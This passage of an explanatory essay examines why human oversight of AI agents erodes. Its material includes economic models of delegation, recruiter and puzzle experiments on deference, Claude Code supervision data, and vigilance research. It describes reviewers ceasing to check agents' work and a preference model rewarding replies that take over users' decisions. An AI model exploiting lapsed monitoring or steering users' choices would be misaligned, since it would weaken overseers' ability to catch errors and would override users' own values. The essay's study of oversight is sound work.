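The principal first gives the final decision to either the worker or the AI. The worker then chooses his effort, e, which is also his chance of learning what every project would bring. His effort has a disutility g(e), which rises at an increasing rate. Everyone knows the probability, E, that the AI learns the same information, which it does at no extra cost. Whichever of them lacks the final decision then reports verifiable findings to the other, who chooses a project.

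| | Principal's expected payoff | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Worker decides | eαB + (1 − e)EB | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e) |
| AI decides | EB + (1 − E)eαB | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e) |

In the first row, the worker picks his own favourite if he learns the payoffs, and otherwise follows the AI's suggestion if it has one. In the second row, the AI picks the principal's favourite if it can, and the worker's suggestion counts only when the AI has found nothing.

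The worker increases his effort until a little more of it would cost him as much as it brings. With g′(e) for the cost of that little more, his effort satisfies

(1 − Eβ)b = g′(e) when the worker decides,

(1 − E)b = g′(e) when the AI decides.

When the AI decides, his findings are useful only in the 1 − E of cases where it fails. When he decides, they are always useful, but using them means giving up the Eβb he could have expected from following the AI. Since β is at most 1, he works at least as hard when he decides as when the AI does. Under either arrangement he works less as E rises, except when he decides and would get nothing from the AI's choice.

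The principal therefore has to weigh the AI's better choices against the worker's extra effort. If E is below α, she should give the AI the final decision when

(effort when the worker decides) / (effort when the AI decides) ≤ (1 − E) / (1 − E/α).

The right-hand side grows as α falls, so the AI should decide when the worker's interests are far enough from the principal's. If E is at least α, the AI should always decide, because even a worker who was certain to succeed would bring the principal only αB.

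#### A worked case

Suppose, with invented values, that g(e) = e²/2, so that g′(e) = e, that B and b are both 1, and that α is 0.8. When the AI decides, the worker's effort is 1 − E and the principal gets

E + 0.8(1 − E)².

The table compares this with what she gets when the worker decides, taking β as 0.5.

| AI's chance of success (E) | Effort if the AI decides | Principal gets | Effort if the worker decides | Principal gets |
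|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.6875 | 0.8125 | 0.720 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.781 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.908 | 0.55 | 0.845 |

A mediocre AI can leave the principal worse off than having no AI. At E = 0.375, an AI with the final decision contributes 0.375, but the worker's contribution falls from 0.80 to 0.3125, because he succeeds less often and his success counts only when the AI has failed. The principal's payoff therefore falls from 0.80 to 0.6875, and it doesn't return to 0.80 until E reaches 0.75. For other values of α, her payoff is lowest at E = 1 − 1/(2α) and returns to its level without the AI at E = 2 − 1/α.

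Who should decide also depends on E. At E = 0.375, the worker puts in 1.3 times as much effort when he decides as when the AI does. This is above the condition's threshold of 1.18, so he should decide. At E = 0.75, he puts in 2.5 times as much, but the threshold rises to 4, so the AI should decide. When E is below 0.75, however, the principal would do better with no AI than with either arrangement.

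Athey and colleagues conclude from results like these that the principal may prefer an AI that is less reliable than the technology allows if workers respond strongly to its quality. She may even want an "antagonistic" AI, which recommends projects the worker dislikes so that he works harder to find an alternative. In Miller (2020), an article from Stanford's business school, Athey gives the example of hiring managers who favour people like themselves. An unbiased AI might motivate them to read every application so that they can argue for their favourites, but the company would still have the bias it wanted to remove. Letting the AI overrule the managers would reduce the bias but also make them less motivated.

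### What the result depends on

A mediocre AI makes the principal worse off only if the worker's effort was worth a lot to her and that effort falls sharply. With the same cost of effort and α at 0.5 or less, every improvement in an AI that has the final decision makes her better off. The same is true for any α if the worker's effort responds weakly enough to the AI's quality.

The order of events matters just as much, because the worker has to choose his effort before he knows whether the AI has succeeded. If he could start work only after the AI reported that it had found nothing, he would put in full effort in those cases. The principal would then get E + 0.8(1 − E), or 0.875 at E = 0.375 instead of 0.6875, and the AI would always help her. Escalation is meant to achieve this, but it works only to the extent that the agent identifies the cases it can't handle.

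In the basic model, the AI learns either everything or nothing, and never makes a confident mistake. In an extension, Athey and colleagues let the AI sometimes recommend the wrong project, but they don't let the worker detect and correct the mistake. Agents at work do make confident mistakes, so supervisors spend much of their effort catching errors, which the model doesn't cover.

The principal also gets nothing from the effort the worker saves. In the worked case, the worker's cost of effort falls from 0.50 without the AI to about 0.20 at E = 0.375. If both sides' payoffs are in dollars and the worker could spend the saved effort on something worth at least what it costs him, the saving of about 0.30 would outweigh the principal's loss of 0.1125. For example, a nurse who spends less time on messages may spend more with patients. The paper's result fits best where the worker has no other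 use for his time, as with a driver who has to stay in the seat.

Athey and colleagues also assume that the AI has no running cost that affects its effort and that it serves only the principal. These assumptions may not hold when an organisation rents the AI. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) instead treats an AI agent as earning the user's payment minus the cost of doing the task, which partly merges the agent with its provider. The paper's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which became more frugal in deciding how much to devote to each task after design changes. If providers have an interest in limiting the cost of each task, the principal has two parties whose effort she can't fully observe.

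### A test with recruiters

The model predicts that people put in less effort when they work with a better AI. To test this, Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters. Each screened 44 job applications, deciding whether the applicant's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. Dell'Acqua knew the correct answers because he built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test.

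He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. He called the 75% version "bad AI" and the 85% version "good AI", but the recruiters read a description of their AI's accuracy instead of these labels. Everyone screened the first four applications without AI. Recruiters assigned AI began using it on the next eight, which came with feedback so that they could learn how far to trust it. Dell'Acqua's main results come from the last 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

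The figures below add the estimated effect of each AI to the averages for recruiters without one.

| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Followed the AI | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | – | 20.2 |
| 75% | 75.4% | about 53% | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74.4% | about 74% | 18.8 |
| 100% | 84.8% | about 85% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. This is the experiment's strongest evidence that a better AI reduces effort. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, did not differ significantly between the two groups.

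The evidence on the quality of their decisions is weaker. The one-point difference in accuracy between the two groups could easily be chance (p of about 0.5). Dell'Acqua bases his conclusion that the worse AI led to better decisions on a second measure, a score from 1 to 10 that gives more credit for correct decisions made with confidence. Recruiters without AI averaged 7.08. Those with the 75% AI scored 0.29 higher, and those with the 85% AI scored 0.08 higher. The difference between the two AI groups is borderline significant (p of 0.05 to 0.06). He attributes most of the benefit of the worse AI to experienced recruiters.

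Some of the results don't fit the theory. In Athey and colleagues' model, workers with no AI should try hardest, but recruiters with no AI spent about as long on each application as those with the 85% AI. Recruiters with the 75% AI were slower than those with no AI, perhaps because they needed time to weigh recommendations they didn't quite trust. Recruiters with either imperfect AI were also no less accurate than those without one, so the experiment doesn't confirm that a mediocre AI can be worse than none.

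In *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post about the experiment, Collins (2024) points out that the AI with 85% accuracy would have done better alone. Recruiters who used it reached only about 74%, because they rejected good recommendations too often. Even those with a perfect AI, which they had been told was right more than 99% of the time, followed it in only about 85% of cases. The recruiters would therefore have been more accurate if they had relied less on their own judgment. This doesn't make inattention safe in general, because the recruiters had little private knowledge to add, whereas a nurse may know things about a patient that no agent has seen.

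Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. The descriptions that recruiters read differed in wording as well as in the percentage. One AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", the other as having performed "well" and made "some mistakes". It isn't clear whether the recruiters reacted to the percentage, the wording or both.

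#### Evidence since then

The HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua was a postdoctoral fellow, has since linked the experiment to agents that manage inboxes and carry out whole workflows. The recruiters in his experiment saw every case and made every decision themselves, so their task was easier than supervising such agents.

In an experiment reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. With one form of AI assistance, they adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. This assistance raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right and made no statistically significant difference on the others. People often followed the AI even though it was unsure, and they had only a limited ability to tell its good suggestions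 from its bad ones. This comparison involved only one AI, so it doesn't show whether a better AI would have made them less careful.

Several other recent papers are theoretical. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability affect their effort, and so whether a better AI improves the joint result. It also summarises two other papers. In the first, by Guan and colleagues (2025), the most accurate machine may not give the best joint performance. In the second, by De Véricourt and Gurkan (2026), supervisors may never learn whether the machine is better than they are. These models show that Athey and colleagues' result doesn't depend on one particular set-up, but not how often it happens in real workplaces.

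### When checking pays

A supervisor who only has to catch errors can work out whether a check is worthwhile in much the same way as the clinic works out whether to escalate a message. Let p be the agent's error rate, q the chance that the reviewer catches an error if she looks, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays if

p × q × L > c.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the reviewer catches 60% of the errors in the work she checks, that an error costs her $50 in trouble and lost bonus, and that a check takes $1 of her time. At an error rate of 10%, a check is worth 0.10 × 0.60 × $50 = $3.00 to her, so she checks. If the agent improves and the error rate falls to 1%, a check is worth only $0.30, so she stops, even though she may be attentive and judge the agent accurately. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee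 AI agents, likewise described adjusting their checks to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI.

Her decision is right for everybody if nobody else suffers from the errors. Now suppose each error costs patients, colleagues or the clinic another $450.

| Error rate | Worth of a check to the reviewer | Worth of a check to everyone together | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
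| 10% | $3.00 | $30.00 | $1.00 |
| 1% | $0.30 | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| 0.1% | $0.03 | $0.30 | $1.00 |

When the agent's error rate is 1%, a check costs $1 and is worth $3, but the reviewer gets only $0.30 of that, so she doesn't check. She stops checking once the error rate falls below about 3.3%, although checking is still worth its cost to everyone together until the rate falls below about 0.33%. Between those two rates, the clinic wants her to keep checking and she has no incentive to.

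The value of a check also depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If she skims and catches only 20% of them, a check at the 1% error rate is worth $1.00 to everyone together, which is what it costs. Requiring her to look at every item doesn't help much if she looks carelessly.

The clinic could try to raise the reviewer's own stake, but this gets more expensive as the agent improves. At a 1% error rate, she would have to lose about $167 per missed error before a $1 check was worth making, and at 0.1%, about $1,670. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if reviewers are paid only according to whether the final output is correct, the cost of sustaining any effort at all grows without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy. The paper builds on a 2025 model by Bastani and Cachon, in which the cost of sustaining a reviewer's effort can also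 grow rapidly as AI becomes more accurate.

Organisations have their own reason to cut back on checks, because people's time can be the largest part of an agent's running costs. According to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the variable costs of running a customer-service agent in banking. Payments for the AI model, which depend on how much text it processes, often make up only 20 to 25%. McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10 to 20% of runs by agents that help banks take on new customers.

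These shares leave out fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent, and they come from McKinsey's own analysis of one kind of work. An agent that writes code uses far more computing, so oversight may be a smaller part of its costs. Where the banking figures apply, halving the time spent on oversight would cut variable costs by 35 to 37.5%, and halving the price of the model would cut them by 10 to 12.5%. McKinsey advises companies to redesign workflows so that fewer cases need review and reviews become simpler. This harms nobody if the better design removes errors, but a company that simply reviews less saves money immediately while its customers may bear much of the loss.

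## Why people hand over judgment and seldom take it back

A reviewer may stop checking an agent's work because the checks are no longer worth the effort, but many handovers begin earlier, when someone wants a quick answer. Suppose a receptionist at the invented clinic can't tell whether a patient with a rash should come in today. The nurse would know, but she is with another patient for twenty minutes, and the receptionist has already interrupted her twice this morning. An agent answers in seconds, at any hour, and nobody finds out that the receptionist had to ask.

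An agent also saves people the effort of starting from nothing. A manager answering an angry patient must work out what went wrong, what to offer and how much to apologise for. If an agent gives her a draft, she only has to decide whether it will do. She may change a few words and send it, even though the agent chose what to offer. Being busy is enough reason for her to do this, even if she doesn't think the agent has better judgment than she does. Each request is so small that it never feels like handing over part of her job.

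### When people prefer or avoid algorithmic advice

People sometimes reject convenient advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which people could rely on forecasts from a statistical model or a person. In several, the task was to predict how well business students would do from details in their applications. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts and how each one turned out. Others made forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than a person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

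Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then change their guess. Everyone received the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, the first group moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the advice, and the second group moved theirs 30%. The preference was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

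The two sets of results are compatible because the people who avoided the model had seen it make mistakes, whereas those who guessed weights had no feedback on whether the advice was good. Many workplace agents resemble the second case because, as at the clinic, the person supervising them never sees their worst errors. If people turn away from an algorithm mainly after seeing it make mistakes, they may keep trusting such an agent.

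### Accepting an answer without scrutiny

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking, as an accountant does with a calculator.

Their experiments used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In an invented example, a notebook and a pen cost $11 together, and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen. Many people will say the pen costs $1, but it costs 50 cents.

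In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 could open a chat with GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the AI give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. The third experiment repeated this with 450 people online. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. These participants had the AI for every puzzle except one, which served as the comparison.

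| Share of answers that were correct | Without AI | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people opened the AI chat for a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Access to the AI raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, although about half of its answers were wrong.

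The figure of 79.8% overstates how often the AI misled people. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves, and participants without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would probably have given it anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure because chance determined who had the AI and when it was wrong. That 14.3-point average includes puzzles for which people never opened the chat. If the AI could affect only the answers of people who consulted it, the fall among those answers was about 27 percentage points (14.3 divided by 0.528). On this estimate, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong lost a correct answer about one time in four, which is still a large effect.

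Someone who follows a wrong answer may also have thought about it. They might read the explanation, try to check it and find it convincing. Shaw and Nave infer surrender from the answers people gave. Across all their experiments, they count 73.2% of the cases in which someone consulted the AI and it was wrong as surrender, but the true share could be lower.

#### Hurry, money and feedback

Time pressure didn't make people consult the AI more. In the second experiment, with 485 participants, those who had 30 seconds per puzzle opened the chat for 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for those with no limit. But participants under time pressure who had used the chat at least twice solved far fewer puzzles when the AI was wrong (12.1%) than when it was right (71.3%).

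Rewards and feedback helped. Participants who received them rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw in the chat, compared with 20.0% among the others, and they followed right answers slightly more often too. So seeing the AI make mistakes didn't put them off it altogether, although the forecasting experiments might have suggested it would. They still did much worse when the AI was wrong than on the puzzle they solved alone. The experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't show which made the difference. Feedback may be harder for an employer to provide, because somebody has to check in each case whether the agent was right.

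People with more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the AI once or never. These results come from a single session with one kind of puzzle, so we can't tell from them whether people learn to resist wrong answers after months with the same system.

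### Handing over personal decisions

The puzzles had correct answers, but many of the decisions people hand over have none, such as whether to end a relationship or how to reply to a colleague's complaint. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. A Claude model rated each conversation for three kinds of risk: that the user might come to believe something false, leave a moral judgment to the AI, or let the AI take over an action or decision that depends on the user's own values.

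Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development. When people handed over actions, the AI most often wrote a complete message, which they appeared to send unchanged before coming back for the next one. When they handed over moral judgments, they asked the AI questions such as "am I wrong?" and accepted its answer. They seldom objected, and because they had asked for the AI's opinion, it rarely had to press it on them.

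Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were much lower in conversations with signs that a user had actually acted, or made a moral judgment, against their own values. In the larger sample, some people who had sent a message written by the AI later wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". But ratings were still above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief.

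A likely explanation is that people rate the help when they receive it and discover the drawbacks later, if at all. Someone who loses a friend over a message the AI helped with has a reason to go back and complain, but someone who accepts a false belief from the AI still thinks it was right. A developer that trains a model on these ratings could inadvertently reward it for taking over decisions. Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model, which scores replies during training, sometimes rated riskier replies higher.

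The evidence is limited because only some users leave ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated an AI that handed the question back to them. Regret was one of the signs used to identify decisions that had gone against a user's values, so low ratings in those cases are to be expected. Although these were mostly private conversations rather than delegated work, a company that judges an agent by whether its staff like using it could make the same mistake as a developer who relies on thumbs-up ratings.

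### When handing over makes sense

Relying on a system doesn't necessarily leave people worse off. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone with GPS who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but still controls where they go. In their view, deferring to an AI is harmful only if it leads people to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that conflict with their values. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

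Their results make a stronger case for delegation than the word "surrender" suggests. The AI in the first experiment was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 45.8% for those without it. If r is the share of puzzles on which the AI is right, and people treat its answers as they did in the experiment, access to the AI improves their accuracy when

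71.0r + 31.5(1 − r) > 45.8, or r > 0.36.

With an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would solve about 67%. They would have been even more accurate if they had followed all of its answers, much as the recruiters with a good AI would have done better if they had overruled it less.

The calculation gives all errors equal weight. That is reasonable for puzzles and for many small tasks at work, such as scheduling a meeting, where checking takes longer than fixing the occasional mistake. At the clinic, though, an agent could make fewer mistakes than the nurse and still do more harm if it made them on the urgent messages.

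People also need a way to tell when the agent is likely to be wrong, and their own confidence helps only a little. In the third experiment, participants were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right, although their more confident answers were somewhat more likely to be correct overall.

### What users of a coding agent do

Experiments last an hour or so, while people may use the same agent at work for months. Anthropic has measured how supervision changes with experience among users of Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions.

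More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They did so in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

#### Less supervision, or a different kind

Anthropic argues that experienced users still supervise, but have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible because users who approve every step can refuse a bad one when the prompt appears, so they have less need to interrupt than users who have switched off the prompts and have no other way to intervene.

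But for the same reason, interruptions could rise even if people supervised less overall. Suppose Claude takes ten actions in each of 100 turns. A user who approves every action makes 1,000 decisions about whether to let it continue. At the experienced users' rate, someone with automatic approval interrupts nine times. The figures would be the same whether she watched the other 91 turns closely or not at all.

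Some interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In Claude's classification of 500,000 interruptions, 32% came from users supplying missing technical context or corrections, which is the kind of intervention a supervisor should make. But 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushes new users towards approving each step. People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so those who remained may have trusted it more from the start. The rise in automatic approval therefore doesn't necessarily mean that each person's trust doubled.

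Anthropic's staff intervened less as Claude improved. Between August and December 2025, their average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among Anthropic's customers, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Approving each step is less practical in a long task, but mistakes also have more opportunities to spread.

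Whether supervision has weakened depends on the share of Claude's mistakes that users catch, which none of these figures measures. If that share stayed the same while automatic approval doubled, users would have found a less tedious way to supervise, but if it fell, they would be supervising less, however often they interrupted.

Some of the supervision now depends on the agent. Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As with escalation at the clinic, the user learns only about the doubts Claude raises. Programmers can at least run tests to find errors that neither they nor Claude noticed. The nurse has no comparable test for a reply to a patient, so her supervision may not develop in the same way.

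#### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures what people still decide for themselves in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. They made 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

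Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show who makes the most important decisions, because Anthropic counts every decision equally. If a user asks for a faster booking page and Claude speeds it up by removing a check for duplicate appointments, Anthropic would count one planning decision by the user and one execution decision by Claude, even though Claude's would matter more to a patient who lost her appointment because of a double booking.

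More knowledgeable users gave Claude more to do. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction in sessions with experts and about five in sessions with novices. Novices reached a verified success, which required evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate or greater expertise. Someone who knows a field well can give precise instructions and recognise a bad result, so delegating a lot can be a sign of competence. However, part of the link between expertise and success may come from the method, because a model judged both from the same transcripts, and one of its signs of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round.

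All these figures come from the company that sells the product and chose the measures. The same caution applies to the company's claim about how much of its programming Claude does, covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The share of code Claude writes also doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

### How a trial becomes the default

An organisation usually begins with a trial that it can end at any time. The clinic example shows how the trial might become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The steps are inferred from separate pieces of evidence, since none of the studies described here follows an organisation through all of them.

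#### Fewer checks

In the first month, the nurse reads a random sample of the messages the agent handled. The agent misses two urgent messages a day out of the 390 it handles, or about 0.5%, so a small sample will often contain none of them.

| Handled messages the nurse reads | Chance that she finds no missed urgent message |
|---|---|
| 20 | 90% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 300 | 21% |

Suppose she reads 100 and finds nothing wrong. The manager is pleased and asks her to read 20 a month from then on. Even if the agent doesn't improve, the smaller sample will show no errors nine times out of ten. The clinic then has a growing record of checks that found nothing, each of which had little chance of finding a problem.

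#### New staffing and targets

The nurse now has spare time, so the manager gives her a vaccination clinic to run. Patients learn that they get a reply within a minute and start writing more often. If the clinic used to receive 400 messages a day and now receives 600, reading them all would take 50% longer than it did before the trial. The manager also sets a target of answering within five minutes, which no nurse could meet by reading every message.

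By this stage, full human review looks like an obstacle to the service. At Anthropic, human review of code has similarly become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web. An organisation in that position can hire reviewers, slow the agent down or review less. Reviewing less requires no new money and is easy to do without announcing it.

#### Less knowledge of individual cases

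When the nurse read everything, she learned that one patient writes about every headache and another plays down serious pain. She knew who had recently lost a husband and who had stopped taking a medicine. She learned all this just by doing the work, and much of it was never in the records.

A year later, she receives ten messages a day from people she hardly knows, each with the agent's summary. She can still overrule the agent, but she has less to base her decision on. A nurse who joins after the trial never had this knowledge and may not realise that anything is missing.

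Bainbridge (1983) described the same problem among operators of industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*. An operator who controls a process by hand keeps track of what it is doing and what it will probably do next. Someone who takes over from an automatic system has to work this out first, and may have to act before they have finished.

#### Declining skill

Bainbridge also argued that people lose skills they don't use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be skilled at running it. Yet the operator has to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal operation. This loss can go unnoticed for a long time, because the first people to supervise an automated system learned the job by doing it. Their successors won't have had that practice. Bainbridge drew this argument from research on plant operators and didn't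 measure how fast skill declines.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) attempted such a measurement in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but their doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

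Shaw and Nave cite the study as evidence that repeatedly deferring to an AI can erode a doctor's own performance. That may be right, but the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI. Each period had different patients, who could have differed in ways other than age and sex. Adjusting for those two didn't remove the difference in results. The centres were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations (734 of them with AI) compared with 795 in the first, and hurried or tired doctors may find fewer adenomas.

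Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the AI switched on, which is also below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived. If lost skill were the only cause, we would expect the AI to make up for it, so workload or a change in the patients may explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the AI's marks, a habit that could disappear after a few weeks without it. The study gives reason to worry about a decline in unaided performance, but it doesn't establish how much of the decline the AI caused or whether it would last.

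#### The cost of going back

Using the agent was a choice at the start of the trial, but it is now the clinic's default. To stop, the clinic would have to hire or move staff, retrain them, abandon the five-minute target and explain to patients why replies take longer. It could have stopped without doing any of this when the nurse still read every message.

Suppose, with invented figures, that going back to the nurse would cost $20,000 and the manager looks one year ahead. She will switch only if the agent is worse than the nurse by more than $20,000 over the year, or about $385 a week. An agent that is $300 a week worse would never have passed the original trial, but it is now cheaper to keep. Keeping it is the right decision for the year on these figures, so her choice doesn't come from laziness or attachment to the technology. If staff turnover and lack of practice later raise the cost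 of going back to $40,000, the agent can be almost $770 a week worse before she has a reason to give it up.

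## Why monitoring an agent fails when attention is divided

At the invented clinic, the nurse now gives vaccinations and supervises the agent in the time left over. Only 2 of the 390 messages the agent handles each day need anything from her. Watching for rare faults is tiring, even though it looks like light work, and people who do it alongside other work can miss most of them.

### Watching for rare events

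Research on this problem began with British aircrews in the Second World War, who watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines during long patrols over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews, recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his experiments, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a clock face in small steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch.

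Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments it was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Mackworth could reduce or remove it with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on people's performance, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research. Urging people to pay attention had no effect, so only reminding the nurse to be careful is unlikely to help much.

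Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that performance declines because the watcher has to keep judging one event after another without a rest, which uses up mental resources faster than they recover. They reject boredom as the explanation. In the experiments they review, people rated watching as demanding and were more distressed and less engaged afterward. Blood flow in the brain also declined along with performance.

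#### What gets worse during a watch

A nurse who misses an urgent message may have seen nothing unusual in it, or may have seen something and decided it wasn't worth acting on. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Suppose she scores every message for how worrying it looks. Routine messages average 0 and urgent ones average 2, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, which psychologists write as d′. She acts on any score above 1, and this cutoff is her criterion.

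| What changes | Urgent messages she acts on | Routine messages she acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | 16% |
| Her criterion rises from 1 to 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Her sensitivity falls from 2 to 1 | 50% | 16% |
| She stops looking half the time | 42% | 8% |

She would miss the same number of urgent messages with a stricter criterion as with a loss of sensitivity, and only her false alarms would show which had occurred. Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which of the two explains the decrement. Many studies suggest that people adopt a stricter criterion, perhaps because they learn during the watch how rare the signals are. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, losses of sensitivity seem to occur only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals, rapid events or a load on memory.

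Lapses of attention complicate the dispute. *The vigilance decrement* points out that a person who looks away or daydreams for part of a watch will make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms, which can look like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. For the last row of the table, the standard formulas give a sensitivity of 1.2 and a criterion of 1.4, although neither changed while the nurse was looking.

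The decrement also doesn't appear in every task. In one set of experiments with 6 to 36 sources to watch, it was small or absent even after several hours, although people still missed many signals. In another experiment, with three displays, it began with the first signals. Rare faults are a more consistent problem for supervisors, because people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are less frequent. The clinic's nurse knows from experience that the next message is almost certainly routine. A strict criterion is a natural response, but it could lead her to read a message about chest pain and move on.

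### Watching while doing something else

Mackworth's volunteers had only the clock to watch. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied what happens when people have other work, using a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tested 40 people in two experiments, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), gives the details for 24 people who did three tasks at once.

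They did two of the tasks by hand, using a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window and switching pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. Software handled the third task, watching four gauges. Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, a pointer moved away from its normal position. Usually the software detected this, lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key.

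The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the target and the fuel. They also said that the software was not completely reliable and that people had to catch whatever it missed. The groups differed only in how often the software missed something.

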